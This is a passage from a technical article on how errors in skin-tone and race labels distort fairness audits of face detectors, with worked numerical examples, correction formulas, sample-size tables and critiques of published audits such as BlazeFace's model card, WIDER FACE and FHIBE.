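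Results for the middle types are the most misleading for this reason, and the distortion can be much larger when annotators tend to err in one direction. Suppose an audit has 1,000 light, 1,000 medium and 1,000 dark faces with true miss rates of 2%, 2% and 8%, and annotators label 30% of the dark faces "medium", whether or not the detector found them. The medium group now has 1,300 faces and 44 misses, a rate of 3.4%. The detector therefore appears to miss medium faces 1.4 points more often than light faces, although the true rates are equal. If the true rates had been 4% for light and 3% for medium, the same labeling errors would have raised the medium rate to 4.2% and made the detector appear to do worse on medium faces than on light ones.

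*Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect* (Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin, 1990) gives examples of both effects in medical data, along with two in which the slope across all the categories changed direction. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* describes a three-level case where records mix up only levels 2 and 3. Comparisons of level 2 or level 3 with level 1 can then move in either direction, while the comparison between levels 2 and 3 shrinks unless the records are wrong more often than right. In the table above, the gap between types V and VI likewise shrinks from 4 points to 3.1.

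The direction of a trend is more reliable than any one comparison. *When will nondifferential misclassification of an exposure preserve the direction* (1994) proves that non-differential error cannot reverse a steadily rising or falling trend if the average recorded value rises with the true one. Photo-assigned Fitzpatrick labels probably meet that condition, since annotators rank faces fairly consistently even when they disagree about the exact label. So if the miss rate rises across the six labels, an auditor can be more confident that it rises with skin tone than that type V has a miss rate of 5.3%. This assumes that the error is non-differential and that the true miss rate moves in one direction along the scale.

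The simple formula is still inaccurate after the six types are merged into two groups. Jurek and colleagues warn that collapsing categories can turn non-differential error into differential error, and the detector in the table is an example. If the groups are I–III and IV–VI, only confusion between types III and IV puts a face in the wrong group. Type IV faces have the lowest miss rate in the darker group, so the faces that annotators wrongly move out of that group are easier to detect, on average, than those that remain. The true gap is 4.3 points and 95% of the merged labels are right, so the formula predicts a measured gap of 3.9 points. The measured gap is actually 4.2 points, and an auditor who used the formula to correct it would report 4.7.

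### Lighting that affects both the label and the detector

Differential error is a particular danger in face detection because a dim or overexposed photograph can mislead both the annotator and the detector. In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 lighter-skinned and 1,000 darker-skinned people, 20% of each group appear in dim images. The detector misses 10% of faces in dim images and 2% in normal light, regardless of skin tone, so it misses 36 people in each group. However, the annotators mistake shadow for darker skin and label half of the lighter-skinned people in dim images "darker".

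| Group | People | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly lighter | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |
| Truly darker | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |
| "Lighter" label | 900 | 26 | 2.9% |
| "Darker" label | 1,100 | 46 | 4.2% |

The audit shows a gap of 1.3 points even though the detector treats the two groups identically. Only 100 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, so a check of overall accuracy would show that 95% are correct. But the 100 mislabeled people all come from images in which misses are five times as common.

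The opposite mistake can hide a real gap. Suppose an audit includes 1,000 darker-skinned and 1,000 lighter-skinned people, and 20% of each group appear in overexposed images. The detector misses 18% of darker-skinned and 10% of lighter-skinned people in those images, and 3% and 2% in normal light. The true miss rates are 6.0% and 3.6%, a gap of 2.4 points. If annotators, misled by washed-out skin, label half of the overexposed darker-skinned people "lighter", they move 18 missed faces into the lighter group. The measured rates become 4.7% for "darker" and 4.9% for "lighter", so the detector appears slightly worse for lighter-skinned people.

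An auditor cannot tell from either example which way wrong labels will shift the measured gap in a real test set, which may contain both kinds of image. Having a program assign the labels does not avoid the problem. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) mentions face detection as a task where researchers may use a separate classifier to estimate people's groups because the images come without labels. That classifier works from the same pixels as the detector, so poor lighting can cause both to fail on the same face.

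The best-documented cases come from lending and insurance in the United States, where companies often may not ask customers their race and analysts infer it from names and addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with an invented lender and two neighbourhoods. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood measures rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. Since 70% of the labels are right, the attenuation formula would give a measured gap of 16 points. Neighbourhood affects both the label and the outcome here, as lighting does in a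 face-detection audit.

Their other example shows that labelling errors can inflate a gap even when the disadvantaged group is approved more often within each neighbourhood. The lender approves 80% of group B and 70% of group A in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of B and 20% of A in the poor one. The true gap still favours A by 10 points because more of A lives in the rich neighbourhood, but the analyst measures a gap of 46 points.

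Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured both mixing and differential error in real records. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race when registering, with average car-insurance premiums for people of their age, sex and postcode. They also used a program to infer each voter's race from first name, surname and location. About 74% of the voters it labelled Black and 86% of those it labelled White had stated that race themselves.

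The Black–White difference in monthly premiums was $2.66 when voters were grouped by the race they reported. To isolate the effect of mixing, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium for their stated race and then compared the groups that the program had formed. The difference fell to $1.71, close to the $1.60 that the two-group formula gives. But with actual premiums, the difference between the program's groups was $3.42, larger than the true $2.66. The program made more errors in neighbourhoods where one race predominated, and those errors were still related to premiums after the researchers accounted for local income, poverty and unemployment. The same labels reduced the Asian–White difference from $2.04 to $1.77.

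These results are about insurance prices and inferred race, so they don't measure the size of the effect in face detection. But they show that fairly accurate labels can inflate one gap and shrink another in the same data. An auditor who knows only that 80% of the labels are right cannot tell whether a measured gap is too large or too small.

### When race replaces skin tone in a regression

Label error can also change which cause an audit identifies. Howard and colleagues tested this with the 345 volunteers whose cheeks they had measured with a colorimeter. They invented a face-recognition score for each person, representing how well two images of that person matched:

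score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × lightness + random noise

Race was deliberately left out of the formula. Lightness was the colorimeter reading, rescaled so that its coefficient of 0.01 was the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.03, so no single characteristic determined the score.

The team then analysed the scores as if their source were unknown. They drew 1,000 samples of 345 people from the volunteers, with replacement, and used a standard selection procedure to choose among gender, age, lightness and race for each sample. The procedure keeps a variable if adding it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. They ran the analysis once with the colorimeter readings and once with lightness values from photographs taken in the same laboratory with different cameras on different dates.

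| Source of the lightness values | Models that included lightness | Models that included race |
|---|---|---|
| Colorimeter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Poorly controlled photographs | 29.2% | 99.6% |

When lightness was measured with the colorimeter, the procedure nearly always identified it as the real cause. Race was included in 16.5% of models, about what chance would produce, because this selection rule keeps an irrelevant variable roughly 16% of the time. When lightness was estimated from the photographs, almost every model included race and fewer than a third included lightness. The estimated effect of lightness fell from 0.01 to 0.003.

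Race picked up the effect of skin lightness in the model because it was correlated with true lightness and, unlike the lightness values, contained no measurement error. After the photographs added error to those values, race predicted a person's actual skin colour better than they did. Non-differential error was enough to cause this because the model included a second variable that was related to skin tone and more accurately recorded.

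Howard and colleagues studied recognition scores and noisy lightness values, so applying their result to missed faces and Fitzpatrick labels is an inference, though a reasonable one if the labels are only loosely related to skin tone. Photo-assigned labels might behave differently, because annotators partly allow for lighting and may also use the person's apparent race. A regression could then have the opposite error and show an effect of race as an effect of "skin type". A regression that includes both race and photo-assigned labels is therefore not evidence of which one matters.

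### Checking labels against a better measure

The most useful remedy is to compare some people's labels with colorimeter readings. This gives direct estimates of a and b, although they are imprecise when the sample is small. If an auditor checks 100 "darker" and 100 "lighter" labels and finds that 80 of each are correct, the best estimate of a + b − 1 is 0.6, with a 95% range from about 0.49 to 0.71. A measured gap of 2.4 points then corresponds to a true gap of 3.4 to 4.9 points, before allowing for chance variation in the misses.

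The people whose labels are checked should come from the audit's own test set. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) studied the case where one dataset contains outcomes and another contains true groups, but no dataset contains both. They prove that analysts then generally cannot determine the gap, however large the datasets are. Analysts can calculate only the range of gaps consistent with both datasets.

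For rare events such as missed faces, that range can be too wide to be useful. In the earlier example, the measured miss rates were 5.2% and 2.8%, with 1,000 people per label and 200 wrong labels in each group, so the detector missed 80 people in total. All 80 could be darker-skinned, or all 80 could be lighter-skinned, because each group has more wrong labels than misses. The true gap could therefore be anything from 8 percentage points in one direction to 8 in the other. To narrow the range, the auditor has to check the labels or assume something about how label errors relate to misses.

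Checking the labels means measuring the true group of people whose faces the detector missed as well as those it found. A random subsample is inefficient, since 200 people from the dim-image example would include only about seven whose faces were missed. It is better to check every missed face and a random sample of the others. In that example, the auditor would find that 36 of the 46 missed people labeled "darker" were darker-skinned. From the sample, the auditor would estimate that about 964 of the 1,054 found people with that label were also darker-skinned. That makes 36 misses among about 1,000 darker-skinned people, or 3.6%, which is the correct rate. This method requires an accurate measure and access to the people, but no assumption about whether the error is differential.

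### Dividing by a + b − 1

An auditor who is willing to assume non-differential error can reverse the attenuation by dividing the measured gap by a + b − 1. In the first example, 2.4 divided by 0.6 gives back the true 4 points. Rearranging the same equations gives each group's own rate:

true rate for darker = (b × "darker" rate − (1 − a) × "lighter" rate) / (a + b − 1)

true rate for lighter = (a × "lighter" rate − (1 − b) × "darker" rate) / (a + b − 1)

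Calculating the corrected rates is a useful check. If the measured rates had been 5.2% and 1.0%, the corrected rate for lighter-skinned people would be −0.4%, which is impossible. A clearly negative rate means that a or b is wrong, that the error is differential, or that the groups are too small.

With six types, the auditor multiplies the measured rates by the inverse of the matrix Q. Both corrections magnify random variation along with the gap. Dividing by 0.6 makes the margin of error 1.7 times as wide, and in the six-type table, the inverse can magnify random variation in some contrasts between types by a factor of up to 2.3.

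The correction increases the error if its main assumption is false. In the dim-image example, a is 0.91 and b is 1, so the auditor would raise a false gap of 1.3 points to 1.4. Borrowing a and b from another dataset is also risky, even with the same annotators, because both shares depend on the mix of people. The auditor would do better to borrow the rates at which annotators correctly label people of each true group and recalculate a and b for the new mix, but those rates may change with the lighting.

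### Testing a range of assumptions

When nobody can measure the true groups, an auditor can still ask how bad the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, developed a method for medical software when patients' race is uncertain. One of the error rates it covers is the false negative rate, which in face detection is the miss rate. For the darker group, their formula for the error in the measured miss rate is:

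measured rate − true rate = [M × (1 − m) × e₁ − m × (1 − M) × e₂] / s

Here M is the overall miss rate, m is the measured miss rate for faces labeled "darker", and s is the true share of darker-skinned people. The two unknowns are e₁ and e₂. Among missed faces, e₁ is the share labeled "darker" minus the share who are truly darker-skinned, and e₂ is the same difference among found faces.

In the dim-image example, 46 of the 72 missed people are labeled "darker" but only 36 are darker-skinned, so e₁ is 0.139. The corresponding overcount among found faces, e₂, is 0.047. The formula gives an error of 0.58 points, which matches the difference between the measured 4.18% and the true 3.6%. An auditor wouldn't know e₁ and e₂ but could try a range of values. If the labels overcount darker-skinned people by 0.05 among both missed and found faces, the gap stays at 1.3 points. If the overcount is 0.14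 among missed faces, the gap disappears. The auditor can report that threshold, and readers can judge whether poor lighting could plausibly cause an overcount that large.

Wastvedt and colleagues recalculate the result for each pair of assumed errors and for many resampled versions of the data, then report the lowest and highest limits. The resulting interval covers both chance and label error, but its reliability depends on the range of errors the auditor considered.

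A related technique, probabilistic bias analysis, draws the unknown error rates at random from plausible ranges and corrects the result for each draw. *Cat exposure and asthma outcomes in a cohort of children* uses it to account for errors in the records of which children lived with cats. The researchers assumed that the records correctly identified between 90% and 100% of unexposed children, and tried several ranges for exposed children, from 20–40% up to 50–70%. In every scenario, the corrected odds ratios for asthma attacks fell on both sides of 1, the value for no association, so the results did not show whether cats made attacks more or less likely. A face-detection auditor could apply the technique to a and b. But the researchers assumed non-differential error throughout, and an audit that copied this assumption would leave out the effect of lighting.

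Repeating the audit with another skin measure is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) grouped the faces in AffectNet, a dataset for recognising facial expressions, by individual typology angle and again by lightness and hue. They conclude that grouping by typology angle may hide disparities affecting darker-skinned people. Only about 2% of the faces had dark skin, and both measures were calculated from pixel values, which depend on lighting. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of measure matters, but not which measure is more accurate.

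Some auditors leave out faces with doubtful labels, so their audits have missing labels instead of wrong ones. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that an audit with missing labels can no longer show whom a system harmed or whether a fix reduced the disparity it targeted.

### Comparing people in similar light

Recording the lighting of each image deals with the problem closer to its source. In the dim-image example, the detector missed 30 of the 300 people labeled "darker" in dim images and 10 of the 100 labeled "lighter", which is 10% of each group. In normal light it missed 2% of each group, so the false gap disappears when the auditor compares people within each lighting condition.

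The same comparison recovers most of the hidden gap in the overexposed example. In normal light the labels were right, so the measured gap is the true 1 point. In overexposed images the measured rates are 18% and 12.7%, a gap of 5.3 points instead of the true 8. Normal-light images make up 80% of the total and overexposed images 20%, so the weighted average gap is 1.9 points, against a true 2.4. The remaining shortfall is ordinary attenuation. An auditor who knew that only two-thirds of the "lighter" labels in overexposed images were right could divide 5.3 by 0.67 to get about 8, then reweight to recover the 2.4.

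This works only if label errors are unrelated to misses within each lighting condition. A split into "dim" and "normal" is crude, so the darkest of the dim images may still produce more label errors and more misses. Blur, distance and an averted face may also affect both the annotator and the detector, so an auditor should record them too.

The auditor also needs to judge lighting from the scene, because the brightness of a face depends on skin tone. Otherwise dark-skinned people in normal light would count as dimly lit, and comparing people in similar light would remove part of the gap the audit was meant to measure. Even with accurate lighting records, this comparison leaves out any disadvantage from a camera or venue that tends to leave dark-skinned people badly lit. The results should therefore include both the overall gap and the gap within each lighting condition.

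### How many faces an audit needs

Non-differential error also makes an audit more expensive, because a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. The usual formula for the number of faces needed in each of two equal groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the audit would detect the difference in four out of five attempts. If every label is right, an auditor needs about 1,140 faces per group to distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 4%. If only 80% of the faces in each labeled group belong there, the expected measured rates become 2.4% and 3.6%, and the auditor needs about 3,170 faces per group.

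| Share of both labels that are right | Expected gap (points) | Faces needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 1,140 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1,780 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 3,170 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 7,130 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 28,500 |

The number of faces needed grows by a factor of roughly 1 / (a + b − 1)². Raising label accuracy from 80% to 90% reduces that number by almost 1,400 per group, so paying for more annotators per face may be cheaper than collecting more photographs.

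These numbers apply only if the images are independent, and several images of one person are not. If each person appears in k images and r is the correlation between the detector's results on images of the same person, the audit needs 1 + (k − 1) × r times as many images. With 15 videos per person, as in Casual Conversations, and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 3.8. Even with perfect labels, the auditor would need about 4,330 videos of 289 people in each group. An auditor who treated the videos as independent would think 76 people per group were enough.

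Audits that keep all six types can also choose between a general test for any difference between the categories and a test for a steady trend across them. Wang and Gustafson prove that, when outcomes vary equally within each category, non-differential error can never increase the power of the general test. The trend test usually loses power too, but not always. In the most extreme of their simulated cases with mild, well-behaved errors, its power rose from 80% with correct labels to 92.7% with wrong ones. Such gains occurred mostly when the errors spread people more evenly across the categories. They are rare and hard to predict, and the paper advises against counting on them.

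A larger sample cannot correct differential error, and it makes the false result more convincing. In the dim-image example, the 1.3-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors from zero with 2,000 people, and a careful auditor would call it inconclusive. With 20,000 people and the same labelling error rates, the gap is about five standard errors from zero.

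## What published face-detector audits show

Few researchers or companies have published face-detection results by skin tone. Most of the published results show lower scores for darker-skinned people, but the size of the difference varies widely, and much of that variation comes from the photographs, the scoring and the labels. The auditors below grouped people either by labels assigned from photographs or by skin colours that people picked for themselves. None reports asking people how they sunburn or measuring their skin with an instrument.

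### Faces lost when the photograph gets worse

The largest audit, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested three commercial services, from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three academic models, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. The researchers took 66,662 photographs from four datasets and made 75 damaged copies of each, applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and digital noise, at five strengths.

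Only one of the four datasets, Casual Conversations, had skin labels, so the skin-tone results rest on 21,444 frames, each from a different video. The audit grouped these labels, which were assigned from photos, into types I–III and IV–VI. All six detectors did worse on the darker group, and every difference was statistically significant. An earlier version, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021), covered only the commercial services and put the chance of an error about 25% higher for types IV–VI. If a detector made errors on 10% of the damaged images of lighter-skinned people, it would make errors on about 12.5% of those of darker-skinned people.

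These audits measured error as the difference between a detector's output on an undamaged photograph and its output on damaged copies. The datasets had no hand-drawn boxes around faces, so the researchers treated the output on the undamaged photograph as the truth. In the earlier version, an error was any change in the number of faces found. A face that the detector missed in both the original and the damaged copy therefore didn't count as an error.

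Counting only the faces that a detector finds in the original photograph but misses in the damaged copy can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose a detector misses 1 of 100 lighter-skinned people in the originals and 11 in the copies, and misses 6 of 100 darker-skinned people in the originals and 14 in the copies. If every face missed in an original is also missed in its copy, the audit counts 10 errors for the lighter group and 8 for the darker group, although the detector missed more darker-skinned people in both sets. This probably mattered little for the commercial services, because Dooley and colleagues report error rates far below 1% on undamaged images. They also drew boxes by hand on 772 images and found that their face-count measure correlated at 0.91 with ordinary precision scores.

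Surprisingly, the difference between lighter and darker groups fell to zero in dimly lit videos. A gap that appears only in bright light is hard to explain by annotators mistaking shadow for dark skin. Each actor also has a single label for all their videos, so one dark video has little influence on it. The gap may have disappeared because poor light makes faces in damaged images hard to detect regardless of skin type. The bright and dim comparisons also involve different people. Hazirbas and colleagues selected two videos per actor, including a dark one where possible, but only 37.3% of the selected videos were dark, so at least a quarter of the actors had no dark video.

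Label errors probably made the measured difference too small. About a third of the actors have type III or IV, next to the boundary between the groups, so random errors can put them in the wrong group and shrink the difference. A bigger weakness is that the audit's rank tests assume independent observations, but the frames show at most 3,011 actors, with about seven frames each. The audit's margins of error are therefore probably too narrow. Some videos also show two people but have labels for only one.

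The finding that detectors missed darker-skinned people's faces more often than lighter-skinned people's when images were damaged is still fairly convincing, because it held for six detectors from different developers. The researchers tested the commercial services in May 2021, so the finding describes those services as they were then.

### Audits with too few faces

BlazeFace is a small, fast Google detector for phones. In the model card for its rear-camera version, Kartynnik (2021) reports results for five skin-tone groups "roughly aligned" with Fitzpatrick types. Google merged types I and II because annotators had trouble telling them apart in photographs. Each group had 100 images with one face each, and recall ranged from 98% to 100%.

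The worst group's recall of 98% means 2 misses in 100 images, and the 95% interval for its true miss rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%. For a group with no misses, the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. These intervals overlap so much that the audit can't distinguish the worst group from the best. Average recall across the groups was 99.2%, or four misses in 500 images. If those four misses were distributed among the groups at random, at least one group would have two or more 81% of the time.

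The card therefore can't show that BlazeFace performs equally well on the groups, either. A group with a true miss rate of 5% would still have a 12% chance of two or fewer misses. An auditor would need about 2,300 faces per group to distinguish a 1% miss rate from a 2% one with the usual 80% power. With so few misses, better skin labels would hardly have helped. The comparison by perceived gender used 500 images per group and found recall of 99.6% and 98.2%, or 2 misses against 9. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the skin-tone result, but it is still borderline.

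The photographs were also easy for the detector. They came from the same augmented-reality phone app as the training images, and Kartynnik limits the detector's intended use to prominent faces within about five metres of the camera.

Google's *Face Detection*, an undated model card for its cloud service, covers harder photographs and many more faces. Paid annotators judged skin tone from the images, but the card doesn't name the scale they used. It reports differences in recall of less than 3 points for skin tone, gender presentation and age, and calls them "relatively small". Differences of that size can be large relative to the share of faces the detector misses. In one of the card's charts, recall by face size was between 91% and 94%, so the detector missed 6% to 9% of faces. A detector that missed 6% of one group and 8.9% of another would fit the card's description while missing the second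 group almost 50% more often.

The card shows results only for categories with more than 400 faces. This avoids the BlazeFace problem, but it could also leave out the darkest skin tones if the test set had few of them.

Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, built a test set called F2LA from web photographs. Annotators gave each face one of six colour names (very fair, fair, medium, olive, brown or black), which the paper presents as the Fitzpatrick scale, although the names don't describe burning or tanning. The researchers ran four detectors on 288 test faces and reported the standard deviation of detection rates across skin tones for three of the detectors.

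With so few faces, the standard deviations would be large by chance alone. If the 288 faces were spread evenly over the six groups, each group would have 48. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation that chance would typically produce if each detector found all six groups equally often.

| Detector | Faces found at an IoU of 0.6 | Reported standard deviation (points) | Expected from chance alone (points) |
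|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 62% | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| BlazeFace | 48% | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| RetinaFace | 83% | 7.0 | 5.0 |

On that assumption, the differences between skin tones are not statistically significant on a standard test for any of the three detectors. The figure for BlazeFace is lower than chance alone would typically produce. Mittal and colleagues also write that different detectors favoured different groups.

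The same problem affects their attempt to reduce the disparity. Further training on F2LA's training images raised MTCNN's detection rate to about 85%, and its standard deviation across skin tones fell from 8.4 to 6.5 points. But the standard deviation expected from chance also fell, from 6.4 to about 4.8 points, because detection rates vary less from sample to sample as they approach 100%. The training may therefore not have made the detector any fairer.

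Loosely drawn annotation boxes also caused some successful detections to be counted as misses. When the researchers looked at the faces that RetinaFace and a fourth detector, DSFD, had supposedly missed, they found that the detectors had located many of them well but had drawn tighter boxes than the annotators. If an annotator's box is 130 pixels square and the detector's is 100 pixels square and lies entirely inside it, the IoU is 0.59, so the face counts as missed at the 0.6 threshold. Mittal and colleagues think this lowered the scores for men in particular, because the affected photographs showed men with small faces. The same problem could distort a skin-tone comparison if annotators drew looser boxes for some groups.

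Annotators could also mark skin tone as "unsure", an option meant for black-and-white photographs. MTCNN and BlazeFace tended to fail on those photographs, so leaving out faces marked "unsure" would remove some of the misses.

F2LA also shows that a detector's score is hard to interpret without knowing the test set. BlazeFace found about 66% of the F2LA faces at an IoU of 0.5, while its model card reports recall of 98% or more for every skin-tone group. The two tests used different versions of the detector (F2LA used the front-camera version), but the main reason for the gap is probably the photographs. Many F2LA faces are small, and BlazeFace was designed for large ones.

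### One set of photographs, grouped by skin tone and by ethnicity

WIDER FACE is a standard benchmark of 32,203 web photographs containing 393,703 faces, many of them small, blurred or partly hidden. The original dataset has no information about the people shown, but two teams have added some.

*Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) used a commercial service to label perceived skin tone, gender and age. Each face got the majority label from three annotators, or no label if more than one answered "not sure". The team chose WIDER FACE because a detector had already selected the faces in most other datasets. They also make this criticism of the corruption audit. It is fair for some of that audit's images, but not for those from Casual Conversations, which consists of videos of recruited actors.

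Yang and colleagues' main score was recall averaged over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A detected box with an IoU of 0.72 passes five of the ten thresholds, so that face contributes 0.5 to the average. An average recall of 70% doesn't mean that the detector missed 30% of faces, since much of the lost score comes from boxes that were slightly off. A small version of RetinaFace scored lower on darker skin tones. The standard deviation of scores across skin-tone groups was 1.31 points for that version and 0.96 for a larger, more accurate one.

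Yang and colleagues refer only to numbered skin types in their text and don't name the scale. Xiang and colleagues, the Sony AI team behind FHIBE, later tested RetinaFace on WIDER FACE and reported results for six groups numbered I to VI. Their six scores average 70.3% with a standard deviation of 0.94 points, almost identical to the 70.5% and 0.96 points that Yang and colleagues report for the larger RetinaFace. The two teams probably used the same labels. If so, the labels were assigned from photos on a six-step scale that Sony's researchers treated as Fitzpatrick's.

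These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. In Sony's results, each of the three darkest groups has between 449 and 474 faces, and the standard error of a group's score could be as large as 2 points. Annotators also judged each face from a single photograph, so labelling errors caused by poor lighting may have exaggerated the gap.

Anyone reusing the labels should check whether a person or a program assigned them. Amazon Science's *Amazon Alexa WiderFace Demographics*, the notes for the public release, states that annotators labelled about 9,000 training faces and a program trained on those labels assigned the rest, for a total of about 150,000. The paper instead gives 25,000 annotated training faces. Annotators labelled all 12,000 validation faces, so an audit should use those faces.

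Yang and colleagues suggest that some groups may have scored lower because the training data contained fewer of their faces. Giving faces from rarer groups more weight in training reduced the standard deviation across skin tones from 1.31 to 0.98 points for the small RetinaFace and from 0.96 to 0.85 for the larger one. These reductions are consistent with that explanation but too small to confirm it.

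Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the same benchmark by perceived ethnicity (Asian, Black, Indian or White) in *WIDER-FAIR*. They say they avoided skin tone partly because lighting made it hard to judge, and point to two photographs of Barack Obama in which his skin looks quite different. They also argue that ethnicity is closer to the categories in anti-discrimination law, which in the European Union generally refers to racial or ethnic origin.

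The team trained a detector called YOLOv5 on their labelled images and measured recall at IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65. It found Black people's faces least often. To see whether the training data were responsible, they retrained it several times, leaving out one ethnic group each time but testing on the same images:

| Group left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
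| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Recall for Black faces was 3 to 4 points below recall for White faces when the training set included both, and 6.5 points below when it included no Black faces. Including Black faces narrowed the gap, but training-set representation can't fully explain it, because recall for Asian and Indian faces barely changed when the training set included none of them.

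The detector also had higher recall for Indian faces than for White ones, although Indian people have darker skin on average. If skin tone alone determined how often the detector found a face, Indian faces should have had lower recall. Another difference between the groups must matter too, perhaps hairstyles, headwear or the kinds of event in the photographs.

Moussi and colleagues tried to make the groups comparable by removing images with extremely blurred, hidden or tiny faces and giving each group's test faces a similar mix of difficulty. This makes it less likely that poor photographs explain the lower recall for Black people, but it also makes the test easier than WIDER FACE. They also removed every image that contained a face of uncertain ethnicity.

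One person assigned all the ethnicity labels, so nobody can measure how often a second annotator would have disagreed. The team checked the labels by using face-recognition software to turn each face into a list of numbers, and showed that faces with similar numbers usually had the same label. This is evidence of consistency, but the annotator and the software could make the same mistakes, and the check covered only the clearest images. The main advantage of ethnicity labels here is that they are less sensitive to lighting than skin-tone labels, but an auditor can't use them to compare lighter-skinned and darker-skinned Black people.

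### When people choose their own skin tone

Sony AI's FHIBE, published in Nature in November 2025, comes closest to asking people their skin type directly. The people photographed chose their "natural skin tone" from six colour swatches and used the same swatches to choose their "apparent skin tone" in each photograph. Xiang and colleagues tagged each swatch with a name and a Fitzpatrick type, from "Very light (Fitzpatrick Type I)" to "Dark (Fitzpatrick Type VI)".

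FHIBE names its skin-colour swatches after the six individual typology angle (ITA) classes and tags them with Fitzpatrick types, which wrongly treats the two scales as equivalent. Someone who chooses the "Tan" swatch reports a colour, not how easily their skin burns, which Fitzpatrick type is meant to describe. Recording colour is an improvement for a face-detection audit, but the Fitzpatrick tags only add confusion.

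The swatches are also unevenly spaced in lightness. Their published colour values convert to L\* values of about 74, 69, 63, 57, 47 and 35 from type I to type VI. The first three steps are about 6 units each and the last two are 10 to 12, so the darkest groups probably cover a wider range of skin colours than the lighter ones.

Sony's researchers tested two detectors, MTCNN and RetinaFace, on 10,941 faces belonging to 1,981 people. The table shows average recall over the same ten IoU thresholds and each detector's results on WIDER FACE.

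| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE, number of faces | 533 | 1,398 | 1,961 | 1,950 | 1,948 | 3,151 |
| FHIBE, MTCNN | 68% | 72% | 71% | 69% | 66% | 63% |
| FHIBE, RetinaFace | 80% | 80% | 79% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| WIDER FACE, number of faces | 4,794 | 1,569 | 767 | 474 | 449 | 466 |
| WIDER FACE, MTCNN | 60% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 59% | 54% |
| WIDER FACE, RetinaFace | 71% | 72% | 70% | 69% | 70% | 70% |

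On FHIBE, MTCNN's score falls steadily by a total of 9 points from type II to type VI, while RetinaFace's score is almost the same across skin types. The MTCNN result is unlikely to be due to chance. FHIBE has about 5.5 faces per person, but even if all the photographs of a person gave identical results, the 9-point difference would still be about 2.6 standard errors.

The labels probably don't explain the contrast between the detectors, because both processed the same photographs with the same labels. If the labels were too inaccurate to show any pattern, MTCNN's scores would be flat as well. Label errors could still hide a small gap in RetinaFace's scores, but probably not one as large as MTCNN's.

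The accuracy of the labels depends on whether the table uses apparent or natural skin tone, which the researchers don't specify. Apparent skin tone matched the judgement of their own experts for only 53% of images from one data supplier and 48% from the other. Natural skin tone was more consistent when they repeated the question, with agreement of 100% and 72%. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) adds that quality checkers could supply their own label for apparent skin tone if they thought the original was wrong. An audit that uses apparent tone may therefore include some labels assigned from photographs, even though the people pictured chose the original labels.

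It is less clear that skin tone caused MTCNN's gap. People took their own photographs, so the conditions varied between countries. MTCNN also scored lower for people of African ancestry (64%) than for people of Asian ancestry (71%), and its lowest median score for any country was for Kenya. When Xiang and colleagues combined ancestry with skin tone, MTCNN's median was lowest for people of African ancestry who had chosen the lightest swatch, which is hard to explain by dark skin. Those people may be few or may have chosen the wrong swatch, but it could also be that MTCNN scored lower on photographs taken in some African countries, whatever the person's skin tone. Xiang and colleagues suspect that differences between countries come largely from the photographs.

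Their ranking of the largest disparities lists skin type I as MTCNN's worst group and type II as its best, even though type VI has the lowest average in the table. The ranking uses medians, and each face's score can only be a multiple of 0.1 because there are ten thresholds. The published disparity of 0.12 fits a median of 0.7 for type I and 0.8 for type II. Type VI can't have had a lower median than the "worst" group, so it probably also had 0.7, and the ranking listed only one of the tied groups. Someone who read only the ranking would conclude that MTCNN did worst on the lightest-skinned people.

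*FHIBE*, a summary on Springer Nature's website for researchers, reports that models tended to perform better for people with lighter skin, though results varied between models and tasks. In face detection, MTCNN showed this pattern but RetinaFace did not. In whole-body detection on the same photographs, all four detectors tested scored 3 to 5 points higher on type VI than on type I.

### Comparing the results

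Sony's researchers tested the same two detectors on three test sets and used the same score throughout, so their results allow the cleanest comparison. The third set, COCO, labels skin only as "light" or "dark". For the other two, the table groups types I–III and IV–VI and weights each type by its number of faces. A positive number means a higher score for lighter-skinned people.

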